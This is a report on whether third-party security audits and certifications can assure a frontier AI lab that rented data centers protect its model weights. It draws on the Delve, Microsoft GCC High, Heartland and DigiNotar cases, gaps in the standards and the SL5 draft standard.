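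None of these overseers would lose much if someone stole a lab's weights. The theft would not expose the card companies' card numbers, and it would not expose the agencies' documents unless the thief also took them.

### Matching the evidence to the question

The answers below assume that the document covers the service and the building that the lab uses.

| The lab's question | Best standard evidence | Main caution |
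|---|---|---|
| Does the provider have a working process for finding and treating risks? | ISO/IEC 27001 certificate with the statement of applicability | The provider decides which risks to accept |
| Did access controls operate over the past year? | SOC 2 Type 2 report | Small samples can miss a single theft |
| Were there cameras or entry records at the hall? | PCI DSS report | The hall may be outside its scope |
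| Did an assessor look at real settings and code? | FedRAMP Class B, C or D | The lab needs the provider's permission to read the details |
| Did testers play the attacker in the past year? | FedRAMP Rev5 Class C or D | Ask whether they started with an insider's access |
| Which services does the assessment cover? | FedRAMP's public service list | Government and commercial versions may differ |
| What does the provider say about its AI-related controls? | STAR for AI questionnaire | The answers are the provider's own |
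| Has the provider recently fallen short in public? | FedRAMP Marketplace | Not every failure appears there |
| Could one of the provider's executives arrange a theft? | None | A favorable opinion on ordinary access controls does not settle it |
| Would the defenses stop a leading state hacking group? | None | No regime here grades against RAND's levels |
| Has someone already copied the weights? | None | An assessor tests controls and does not search for stolen copies |

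## Reports that were fabricated or approved without the evidence

An audit report gives little assurance if the auditor signed it without examining the evidence, even if it covers the right building and dates. Two cases that became public in 2026 raised this concern. In one, anonymous customers accused Delve, a start-up that prepares companies for audits, of writing the auditors' conclusions itself. In the other, FedRAMP authorized a Microsoft cloud service without documents its reviewers had spent years requesting. The Delve case still consists mostly of allegations, which the company denies. The Microsoft case is better documented and involves no accusation that anyone forged a report.

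### What Delve sold

Delve sells compliance automation software, which is meant to collect evidence of a customer's security, such as cloud settings and training records, and pass it to an outside auditor. Delve had more than 500 customers when Insight Partners led a $32 million investment in it in 2025, according to the firm's *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance*. By March 2026, Delve claimed more than 1,700.

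The main accusations come from DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026), a Substack post by an anonymous customer who had compared notes with others. According to DeepDelver, Delve's salespeople promised that compliance would take ten hours of work instead of hundreds. They first asked $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, then lowered the price to $6,000 when DeepDelver's company mentioned a competitor. The lower price also included an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired testers attack a company's systems. Even the full $6,000 would have paid for only $30 an hour of testing, and DeepDelver says the test never happened.

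Much of the customer's work was accepting forms that Delve had already filled in, including security policies, a list of ten risks and the minutes of a board meeting. DeepDelver's company accepted minutes for a meeting it never held and policies it knew were inaccurate. DeepDelver therefore has a motive to shift some of the blame to Delve, though admitting this is also damaging.

### The leaked reports

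In December 2025, someone emailed several hundred Delve customers to say that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that the accusations were false, but confirmed that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports.

DeepDelver's group analyzed 575 leaked files, 494 of them SOC 2 reports, and found the same sentence about security software on employees' devices in 493 of the reports. Corporate Compliance Insights described the 493 more broadly as nearly identical, and that figure spread widely. The shared sentence is in the system description, for which companies often use templates, so the figure by itself is weak evidence of fraud.

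The auditors' test results are more troubling, because DeepDelver found the same tests and results in all 259 of the Type 2 reports. According to every report, the auditor could not test the deletion of departing customers' data because no customer had left. If each company independently had only a 5% chance of losing a customer during the period its report covered, the chance that none of the 259 did would be about two in a million. Every report also listed cybersecurity insurance as a control, but the result beside it was about a lack of cyber incidents, and the same word was missing from that result each time.

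Some drafts contained the auditor's opinion, tests and results before the customer had supplied a description of its company, a network diagram or a signature. One draft had the cover of one audit firm, Accorian, but the license number of another, Accorp. The cloud hosting section was the same for customers using Amazon, Google or Microsoft, except for the provider's name.

These were drafts, so the auditors could have changed them before issuing the final reports. DeepDelver compared some with the final reports and found no changes to the text except a digital signature. If that was typical, the auditors either tested 259 companies and got the same results every time, or approved results that someone had written in advance.

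### Delve's answer, and what remains in dispute

Inc. reported that Delve published a rebuttal on March 20, a day after the post appeared. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve wrote that it does not issue audit reports and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and reach their own conclusions. Delve called overlapping language normal because many companies adopt the same controls, and said that auditors supply the report templates. It described the prefilled minutes and policies as starting points that customers must edit.

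This answers the complaint about shared descriptions reasonably well, but not the one about blank drafts that already contained finished test results. The auditors, rather than Delve, may have written those results, but they were still written before the evidence was provided.

In a later, more apologetic statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to." Delve was removing some audit firms from its network and had stopped any automation that touched audit work. Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretenses and stolen "our audit tracking spreadsheet." Such a theft would matter for DeepDelver's motives, but the claim supports the view that the spreadsheet is real.

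| Question | What Delve has acknowledged | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Are the leaked files real? | Its spreadsheet and links to draft reports got out | Whether a whistleblower or an attacker took them |
| Did the reports share text? | It used templates, and some overlap is normal | Why the auditors' test results were also the same |
| Who reached the conclusions? | It gave customers a draft report | Whether auditors examined evidence before signing |
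| Did Delve fake evidence? | It supplied prefilled minutes and policies | Whether it encouraged customers to submit them unchanged |

### What happened afterwards

Delve's customers had reports that their own customers no longer trusted. One of them, Scape, said in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls existed and operated independently of Delve. That may well be true, and many other customers may also have had decent security, but they had paid for independent evidence of it and now had to produce that evidence again. Delve offered them free penetration tests and free re-audits by a "peer-reviewed" auditor. DeepDelver's company had already lost several sales when buyers asked follow-up questions, and it spent more than 200 hours redoing the work properly.

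The start-up investor Y Combinator also cut ties with Delve, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*. Insight Partners deleted posts about its investment in Delve and later restored the main one.

ComplianceHub.Wiki lists a lawsuit that names Delve and one of its customers, Berrie AI, as defendants over a data breach at Mercor, a company that hires gig workers to train AI. The complaint is only an accusation, and no court appears to have ruled on Delve's role. TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'* reported a malware infection in LiteLLM, Berrie AI's open-source project. The infection doesn't show that an audit was false, because properly audited companies get hacked too.

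As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public finding by a court, a state accountancy board or the AICPA on whether Delve or its auditors broke the rules. The AICPA's two draft revisions of SOC 2 came after the allegations, but neither is a finding about Delve. New criteria would do little to stop an auditor from signing a report without testing the controls, since existing standards already forbid that.

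### Microsoft's GCC High

GCC High is a set of Microsoft cloud services, including email and Teams, that American agencies and military contractors use for highly sensitive data. ProPublica reconstructed GCC High's FedRAMP review from internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and from interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020, after an outside assessor examined it, and sent it to FedRAMP that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moves between servers and where it is encrypted and decrypted. A lab would want similar diagrams for its weights, because a thief could read them wherever they are decrypted. Microsoft said drawing the diagrams for every service was too challenging, so the reviewers asked it to start with email. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on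 its encryption strategy that left out where encryption and decryption happen.

By October 2023, FedRAMP had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft. It still did not have the diagrams, and its interim director ended the review. Microsoft objected, with the Justice Department's support. At a meeting that December, Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept what the assessor and the department had already found.

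A new director restarted the review in 2024. The new team set aside the argument over diagrams and looked at other evidence, but reviewed only two of the many services. It found fundamental problems, including in how quickly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture." FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024. The team's main reason was that a refusal would affect the agencies already using it. FedRAMP attached conditions and a cover report that warned of unknown risks.

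Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation", fixed problems where possible and has met the conditions. It also says it never received the 2024 team's criticisms. Bergin acknowledged that something was always missing from the diagrams but blamed the lack of a standard for drawing them. His explanation is not very convincing, because reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail and that FedRAMP had given Microsoft a template.

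The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High. It said FedRAMP's general role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. If that is its role, authorizing GCC High with a frank warning was defensible. But the warning helps only agencies that read it and can follow up, and ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff to do so.

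In 2025, Justice Department officials learned that Microsoft was using engineers in China to maintain government systems, including GCC High. The department barred non-citizens from such work without a waiver. A department employee said officials found out from ProPublica's reporting, not from Microsoft or FedRAMP. Microsoft said it had told Justice officials before 2020, but acknowledged that its written security plan for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers. It has since ended the practice. Omissions like this should worry a lab, because it cannot assess insiders whom the provider's documents leave out.

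### Why the safeguards failed or came too late

The examined company paid the assessor in both cases. GCC High's assessors, Coalfire and later Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed, according to a former reviewer. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to tell it in confidence what they would not tell a client or put in a report. Kratos still officially recommended the service, and anyone who read only that recommendation would have missed the assessors' doubts. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and says that Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can lead to loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training. Accreditation gave FedRAMP some power over the assessor, but it didn't stop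 the authorization.

SOC 2 auditors hold state licenses and undergo peer review, but no equivalent of FedRAMP oversees them. A license allows a firm to sign reports but is little evidence of how carefully it tests. DeepDelver accuses Accorp of signing whatever Delve sent and of having no real American office. A license search would not settle either accusation.

Peer review is better suited to catching templated reports because a reviewer can compare several from the same auditor. A customer usually sees only one, which can look fine on its own. A reviewer who pulled three of the 259 reports would have found the same results in all of them. But firms normally have a peer review only every three years, and a new firm's first is usually due about eighteen months after it enrolls, so it could sign hundreds of reports before anyone checked. The Delve allegations came out through a leak, not a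 peer review. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, notes that state boards govern individual accountants and that the SEC, the American securities regulator, steps in when public companies are affected. It is less clear who checks the reports that private companies rely on.

Speed makes weak audits easier to sell. Before DeepDelver's post appeared, accountants were warning that the push for fast, cheap reports could reduce quality and objectivity, as Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* reported. Software can collect records faster, but it can't shorten a three-month observation period. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes an allegation that some audit conclusions existed before the period had ended. The auditor's independence is supposed to prevent this, but an auditor who depends on one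 software company for hundreds of clients has a strong reason not to slow that company down.

Many buyers never open the report. DeepDelver says quite a few large companies just ticked a box. Others needed no special powers to catch the problem. They asked for the documents behind the report, the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, which DeepDelver's company could not honestly provide.

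An honest assessor can also be deceived. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee for allegedly hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from its FedRAMP assessors and telling colleagues to conceal the platform's true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which was not charged, said it had brought the matter to the government. The safeguard in this case was criminal prosecution, which comes after customers have relied on the assessment.

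FedRAMP's strongest safeguard was its power to refuse, and it lost much of that power by letting agencies use GCC High during the review. The Justice Department also had a stake in the outcome, since it had already deployed the service and could not easily remove it. A lab that moves its weights into a new data center and reviews the evidence later will be in a similar position, because acting on a bad finding could mean interrupting a training run. The lab should get the documents before moving the weights, or at least agree on a date by which it will remove the weights if the documents don't arrive.

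### Checks that take about an hour

A reader can't repeat the audit but can look for signs that it wasn't done properly. These checks work best on a full SOC 2 report, except the last, which is for government authorizations.

1. Look up the audit firm in the state accountancy board's public register. The firm's name should match on the cover, in the opinion letter and beside any license number.
2. Search the AICPA's public peer review file for the firm's latest result. If the firm isn't there, ask it for the result and for the date of its next review.
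3. Compare the dates. Be suspicious if the auditor signed a Type 2 report a day or two after the period ended, or if the period began before the provider had the controls in place.
4. Match the categories in the opinion to the tests. DeepDelver says that Duos Edge, which runs small data centers, claimed all five SOC 2 categories in a report that tested only security.
5. Read two pages of the system description and ask whether they could describe any other company. A compute provider's description should mention its own data centers, management network and server hardware.
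6. Pick ten controls and check that each result is about the control beside it. Look for details of what the auditor inspected and how many items were in the sample.
7. Find the controls that the auditor "could not test" and compare the reasons with public news. A report that found no changes in key staff is hard to believe if the provider announced a new head of security that year.
8. Compare the test results with another company's report from the same auditor, if the lab has one. Similar controls are normal, but identical results with identical mistakes are not.
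9. Email the audit firm, using contact details from the register instead of the report, and ask it to confirm that it issued a report with that date.
10. Ask the provider for one underlying document, such as the latest access review or the summary of a penetration test.
11. For a government authorization, ask for any conditions and the cover report. GCC High's authorization was genuine, and the warnings were in the documents attached to it.

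One odd result may be a clerical error, and the auditor should be able to explain it. If the auditor won't answer, or if several checks fail, the lab should treat the provider as unaudited until another firm has examined it.

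## Genuine reports that missed the weakness

A report can pass all of those checks and still miss the weakness that a thief uses. In the four cases below, real assessors or officials examined the company. People dispute how much these examiners missed and why.

| Case | What the company had | What went wrong | Was the weakness in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartland, 2008 | A PCI DSS assessment | Thieves broke into its payment system | Yes |
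| Microsoft's signing key, 2023 | FedRAMP authorization for the email service | Hackers forged logins with a stolen key | Only partly, because the rules on keys were patchy |
| Digital escorts, 2025 | Defense Department approval | Engineers in China helped maintain military systems | Yes, but the security plan left them out |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | A certificate from PricewaterhouseCoopers | A hacker issued false website certificates | Yes |

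### Heartland: compliant in April, breached in May

Heartland Payment Systems processed card payments for American merchants. An assessor found it compliant with PCI DSS, the payment-card security standard, in April 2008. Thieves got into its payment processing system the next month. According to a University of Washington security blog, Heartland didn't notice until Visa and MasterCard spotted suspicious activity. Heartland announced the breach in January 2009. The standard exists to protect systems like the one breached, so there is little doubt that the assessment covered it.

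Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant providers but let it keep processing cards under closer monitoring, according to *Visa puts Heartland on probation over breach but what about RBS WorldPay* (March 2009). The law firm Fox Rothschild wrote in *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009) that Heartland was due back on the list by May 4. Heartland later agreed to pay Visa card issuers up to $60 million.

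In a statement reproduced in *Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant* (2009), Heartland said that assessors had certified it in each of the past five years without any sign of major problems, and that it had changed nothing significant between the April assessment and the intrusion. The card industry replied that Heartland could not have been compliant when the thieves got in. Visa maintained that no breached company had ever turned out to be compliant at the time of its breach. *Visa Security Summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland*, by the blogger Dissent (2009), reports that Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, Ellen Richey, was still expressing confidence in the standard that March.

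Visa's position may well have been true, but it is weak evidence that the standard works. Suppose a standard has 250 requirements and a careful company meets each one 99% of the time, independently of the others. The company has about an 8% chance (0.99^250) of meeting all 250 on any given day. Investigators who arrived without warning would find a violation at about 92% of such companies, including those nobody had attacked. To show that violations cause breaches, Visa would have needed to investigate some unbreached companies just as thoroughly.

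The industry's answer also doesn't help a customer who has to decide beforehand whether to trust a provider. Either the April assessor missed something or Heartland's controls lapsed within weeks, and a customer holding the certificate in May couldn't have detected either. A lab would be in the same position if its provider's auditor said after a theft that the controls must have lapsed since the last test.

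### The signing key that opened government mailboxes

When someone logs in to an online service such as email, the identity system typically issues a token, a small file that identifies the user. It signs the token with a secret key, and the email service accepts any token with a valid signature. Anyone who steals the key can impersonate users without their passwords.

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China did this with a key stolen from Microsoft. The main public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a board of American officials and private experts. The group read mail at 22 organizations and from more than 500 individual accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and traced it to several errors:

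- Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked in 2023.
- Microsoft replaced keys of this type by hand. It stopped doing so altogether in 2021, after the process contributed to a major outage, and had no alert for keys that were too old.
- The key belonged to the system for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let it open business and government mailboxes too.
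- Microsoft did not detect that the forged tokens had never come from its own identity system.

FedRAMP had authorized the email service for government use. But the Board found that government compliance rules "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance." An assessor could have tested everything the rules required and missed the problem. The key also came from a consumer system, which someone assessing a government email service may have had no reason to examine. A lab should therefore ask which shared systems could give access to its machines, including those the provider treats as part of another product.

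The Board found the gap partly by comparing Microsoft with its competitors. Google, for example, kept a database of many of the credentials it issued, so it could recognize one it hadn't issued. On Amazon's cloud, the signature on each request authorized only that action. A lab that rents from several providers can compare them this way and ask the one with the weakest design why it is weaker.

The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion through an alert it had written itself, called "Big Yellow Taxi", which watched a log of access to its mailboxes. The alert had raised false alarms before, but staff investigated this one and contacted Microsoft the same day. They had the log only because the department paid for a premium license. British victims lacked such detailed logs, which made it harder for their government to check what Microsoft told it. The Board recommended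 that providers give customers logs of all access to their business data, including access by the provider itself, at no extra charge, and keep them for at least six months. Logs of the provider's own access would be very useful to a lab worried about insiders at the provider.

Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key, but it lacked the logs to find out and still had no answer when the Board finished its review in March 2024. In a September 2023 post, Microsoft had said the key had probably leaked in a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realized that it had found no such file containing the key, but didn't correct the post until March 12, 2024. A lab that receives an incident notice should ask what evidence supports the stated cause, because a provider that doesn't know how an attacker got in can't be sure the same method won't work again.

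### Digital escorts

The Defense Department case concerned people with legitimate access. According to ProPublica, cloud companies selling to the American government have had to explain since 2011 how they would ensure that staff working with federal data had the right authorizations and background checks. Microsoft wanted engineers in China to help maintain the department's systems, so it had "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, supervise their work.

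ProPublica found that escorts often lacked the skill to police the engineers they were watching. Some were former military personnel with little coding experience. An auditor could have confirmed that every escort had a clearance and every session had an escort, and recorded no exceptions. But an escort who doesn't understand a command can't tell whether it repairs a server or gives an attacker access. ProPublica reported this weakness but did not identify a theft that had exploited it.

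Officials also had little chance to assess the arrangement from the paperwork. The security plan Microsoft gave the department did not mention its operations in China or foreign engineers, according to a copy ProPublica obtained. Microsoft had repeatedly said it disclosed the practice to the government, but declined to comment on the omissions. It used a similar arrangement in GCC, a less restricted government cloud, and told ProPublica it had disclosed the details of that one in its FedRAMP documents.

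Pentagon officials did not notice the use of digital escorts for about a decade, through three administrations, ProPublica reported. It came to light because a source tipped off ProPublica reporter Renee Dudley. Microsoft then stopped using China-based engineers for this work. In September 2025 the Pentagon banned the practice for all its cloud vendors and required them to keep a digital record of maintenance by foreign engineers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025).

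Escorts are a common fix for access problems, including in data halls, where a cloud employee might accompany a guard or a repair technician. A lab should ask where remote maintenance workers are located, whether their escorts could do the same job, and whether the escorts can stop a session. It could also have an engineer attempt something harmless but forbidden to see whether the escort notices.

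### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. A browser accepts a site as genuine if the site presents a certificate from an authority the browser trusts. In 2011, almost any trusted authority could issue a working certificate for any website, so a break-in at DigiNotar could endanger Google's users.

On November 1, 2010, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that DigiNotar's management system for issuing certificates met two European standards. The certification was valid for three years, with yearly surveillance audits. A hacker entered DigiNotar's network seven and a half months after the certification date.

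The security firm Fox-IT investigated the breach. Its chief executive, Prins (2011), wrote in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* that servers were kept in a physically very secure room but could be reached from the company's management network. A single username and weak password gave access to all of them. The investigated servers had no antivirus software, and the public web servers ran outdated software.

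*Black Tulip*, the final report (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), found that the intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed certificates and issued at least 531 false certificates. The signing keys were in a separate hardware module, but the intruder could use them without removing them by sending requests while they were active. The logs were generally on the compromised servers, and the intruder had tampered with them, so a log with no suspicious entries didn't show that a server was safe.

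These weaknesses were within the audit's scope. After the Dutch regulator OPTA withdrew DigiNotar's registration, the trustee handling the company's bankruptcy objected that the audits had never criticized the shared Windows domain, which made every server accessible with one password. OPTA replied in *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012) that an auditor's silence about a measure does not show that the measure meets the standard. It found that DigiNotar had violated the standard's rules on limiting access and separating roles.

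It is less clear why the auditor missed this. In *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, Schultze (2011) asked on a mailing list run by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, whether Mozilla would keep accepting PricewaterhouseCoopers' reports. Another participant said that either the standard allowed serious weaknesses, DigiNotar had hidden something, or the auditor had done a bad job. Nobody on the list could tell which was right, because they had only a one-page certificate. Schultze suggested requiring more of the audit documents. Lucas Adamski suggested refusing an auditor's reports for six months after one of its clients was hacked, for a year after a second case, and permanently after a third. This would make auditors more careful, but it would also punish a good auditor whose client was unlucky.

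A Dutch government review supports the first possibility to some extent. The interior minister summarized it for parliament in *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2012). The review found that audits had concentrated on management systems and needed to look more at the computers themselves. Auditors reported only departures from the standard, so a regulator couldn't see what they had tested, and officials had relied heavily on the audit reports. The minister had already required monthly security scans and yearly penetration tests for authorities serving the government. The minister also planned to have auditors state what they tested and to send the regulator on site visits, but declined to replace private auditors altogether because that would threaten scarce expertise in Dutch companies.

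DigiNotar found some of the false certificates on July 19, 2011, after someone repaired a broken automatic check. It revoked them and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. But it had missed a certificate for Google, which an attacker used to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. On August 28, a Gmail user posted a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. Most other websites had no such check. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and it was bankrupt by September 20.

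### Public certificate logs

Better audits would still have left outsiders dependent on the auditor. Over the next several years, browser makers added a check that anyone could perform, called Certificate Transparency. Google engineers developed it, and since 2018 Chrome has required it for newly issued public certificates. It works roughly like this:

1. The authority sends each certificate to public logs run by different organizations.
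2. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the certificate within a set time, usually a day.
3. The website presents those promises along with its certificate. The browser rejects a certificate that lacks them.
4. Website owners and researchers watch the logs for certificates that nobody asked for.

The logs are hard to alter secretly. Each log has a short fingerprint computed from all of its entries, so changing or deleting an old entry changes the fingerprint. The log's operator can also prove that the newest fingerprint covers every entry an older one covered. An operator could try to show different versions of the log to different people, but those people would discover this if they compared fingerprints.

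In 2015, Google used the logs to discover that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec had passed its audits. After further problems, the major browsers had largely stopped trusting its certificates by the end of 2018. Authorities still need audits, but website owners can now check the logs for false certificates instead of waiting for an auditor to notice them.

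### What could carry over to data centers

A log can't expose a theft of weights as directly as it exposes a false certificate.

| | Website certificates | Weights in a data center |
|---|---|---|
| What can the log contain? | The false certificate itself | Staff access and software changes, but not a secret copy |
| Who would recognize a bad entry? | The website's owner | The lab, if it sees the entries for its own machines |
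| What if the attacker avoids the log? | Browsers reject the certificate | The stolen copy still works |
| What can the victim do afterwards? | Have the certificate revoked | Very little |

The most promising use of such a log is to record the provider's own access. Whenever one of its employees opened a management session on the lab's machines or changed an access rule, the provider would add an entry and send the lab a new fingerprint within minutes. An administrator who turned off two-person approval for ten minutes could not later delete the entry. This would also have helped at DigiNotar, where the intruder could rewrite the records on the servers. The entries need not be public, since publishing them would expose the provider's staff and help attackers, but the public would then depend on the lab to read the log and report honestly.

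A log of approved software could come closer to the browser's refusal. The lab could release its decryption key only to a machine that proved it was running software from a log the lab had checked. This would make it harder for an administrator to load a modified program that copies the weights, although the protection depends on how far the lab can trust the machine's proof.

If a technician attached a device to a running server and read its memory, neither log might contain an entry for it. A door record would show that the technician entered the hall but not what they did inside. An administrator who controls the logging program could also stop it from recording a session. The lab can look for gaps in a continuous record, but a theft that bypassed the logged systems would leave no gap.

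### Do certified companies suffer fewer breaches?

These four cases show that a certified or approved company can have a serious weakness. They don't show that certification is useless, because they leave out the companies where an auditor found a weak password and the company changed it. Suppose 1,000 certified companies suffer 20 breaches in a year while 1,000 similar uncertified companies suffer 60. Journalists could write 20 accurate stories about breaches at certified companies, even though those companies had a third as many breaches as the uncertified ones.

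The evidence on actual rates is limited and mixed. The British government says that organizations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its certification scheme for basic security, make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. But careful organizations are probably more likely to adopt the controls, so the scheme may account for only part of the difference.

The economist Benjamin Edelman found the opposite pattern in a 2009 study of TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites. He compared sites with and without the seal, using data from a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, probably because the seal was easy to get and most useful to sites that people had reason to distrust. Privacy seals are much weaker than a SOC 2 examination, but buyers of cheap, fast audit reports could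 have similar motives.

A good study would separate the effect of certification from other differences between certified and uncertified companies. Large companies are more likely to be certified and also attract more attackers. Certified companies may keep better logs and so discover more of their breaches, which would make them look worse. Researchers could compare the same companies before and after certification, or study a rule that required some companies to get certified but not similar ones. They would also need to count breaches the same way for both groups.

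Researchers would struggle to answer the question for compute providers even with a well-designed study, because there are so few providers. Suppose certification cut the yearly chance of a theft of weights from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test, researchers would need about 2,300 company-years of data in each group. With 15 certified providers and 15 uncertified ones, collecting that much data would take more than 150 years, and researchers would have to know about every theft. Larger samples of ordinary businesses could show whether certification helps against common criminals, but a state hacking group that spends months on one target may get past controls that stop most common criminals.

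## What standard audits leave untested about model weights

To steal model weights, a thief has to find a readable copy, get access to it and move a terabyte or more out of the building. Auditors mostly test access controls, such as logins and doors. They have checked these for banks and hospitals for decades, and the checks are useful to a lab too. They spend much less effort checking how many copies exist or how fast a thief could move one out.

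Auditors have little reason to test for a network speed limit when they check the data that most standards protect. A million card numbers take up about 16 megabytes and would pass through a slow one-megabit-per-second connection in about two minutes, so a speed limit would do a bank almost no good. A 2-terabyte model is 125,000 times larger, so a speed limit can help protect it, but only if somebody builds the limit and checks that it holds.

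### Two studies of the gap

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, surveys widely used standards, including SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's catalog of controls, for assumptions that fail in a data center built to train frontier models. It concludes that the common standards work well in the environments they were designed for, but were not designed for AI training.

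The study examined only documents, so it shows what the standards require, not how secure any data center is. The Foundation considered only data centers with one owner and one tenant. A lab that rents space has the same gaps and also faces risks from the landlord's staff and perhaps other customers.

The second study, *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, comes from another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). It draws on interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, so its findings are informed judgments rather than measurements. IAPS concluded that the AI data centers now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. It prioritized weaknesses that are specific to AI hardware, that require a state's capabilities to exploit, or that fall between the responsibilities of several companies, as many do in rented data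 centers.

Both organizations wrote that no standard existed specifically for AI data centers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July 2026 public draft by NIST staff (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), similarly described a lack of established standards, guidelines and best practices in the field.

### Where the standards fall short

During a long training run, software regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, so that a failed chip doesn't erase weeks of work. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in training clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly. Labs therefore have good reason to save often, but a thief could steal any of these checkpoints. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards don't sufficiently cover access to checkpoint systems or their integrity. General rules on sensitive files would apply if someone had classified the checkpoints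 as sensitive, but an auditor who tests access to the finished model could easily overlook earlier versions in another storage system.

Detection is harder because security tools usually monitor traffic entering or leaving a data center, while most traffic in a training cluster runs between the chips. The Foundation warns that this internal traffic may be too heavy for ordinary monitoring. A thief could use the internal network to gather the weights on a less closely watched machine before sending them out. An auditor might confirm that staff answered every alert without learning that the tools didn't monitor this network. Staff also have a reason to hesitate to act on an alert, because isolating the machines could stop an expensive training run.

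IAPS lists three ways to get stolen weights out: the main network, the management network and covert channels. The management network works through a small computer on each server's motherboard, the baseboard management controller. Guo and Tomlinson cite known weaknesses in these controllers, including some that let an attacker cross from the controller into the server. A SOC 2 auditor will often test who has an account on the management network, but testing what an attacker could do from there takes a different kind of specialist.

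The last gap is protection against emanations, the electromagnetic signals and power fluctuations that computers produce as they work. An attacker who measures them may be able to infer secrets. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this, and independent researchers find it hard to check because the chip designs are secret. Outside classified facilities, data center standards rarely require adequate protection. A thief is unlikely to extract two terabytes of weights this way, but an encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, and a thief who has the key can decrypt a stolen copy of the weights. The threat is mainly from states, so a lab that promises only to stop criminals can reasonably leave emanations out if it tells its readers.

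The two organizations want different people to act. The Foundation for American Innovation addresses labs and operators:

- Start from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and document where AI hardware needs something extra.
- Name weights and checkpoints as critical assets, and protect checkpoint storage like any other highly privileged system.
- Put the management network in the most sensitive category, isolate it and monitor it where possible.
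- Write response plans for events such as weight theft and sabotaged training runs.

IAPS recommends that governments pursue a security standard for AI data centers, developed in phases, along with research funding, a system for sharing news of incidents, and a shift away from Chinese components. It argues that governments should act because a company doesn't bear the full cost of a theft, so it will probably spend too little on preventing one. A standard would also give companies a credible way to show their security to investors, insurers and customers, which a lab in a rented data center lacks.

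### What the SL5 draft would require of a provider

The SL5 Task Force has drafted a standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. The task force is a nonprofit effort whose technical members include security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data center operators, and it wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), the first version, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. A provider that met every requirement in it would still need many other controls to reach SL5.

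The main idea is the "Weight Enclave," a group of machines that have direct access to the weights and are separated from everything else. The enclave sits inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Any system with a network path to the protected information must be in a "Red Zone," a sealed and alarmed space built to rules that American intelligence agencies use. A cloud company normally maintains its servers from its own operations centers. Under this rule, its engineers would have to work from inside a Red Zone or lose their remote access.

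An enclave may run only software that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may type in code and run it on the spot. An outside provider would have to submit its own drivers, monitoring tools and maintenance programs for the same approval, and could not send these machines the updates it sends to all the others. If the provider holds the signing key, a dishonest administrator could approve a program that copies the weights.

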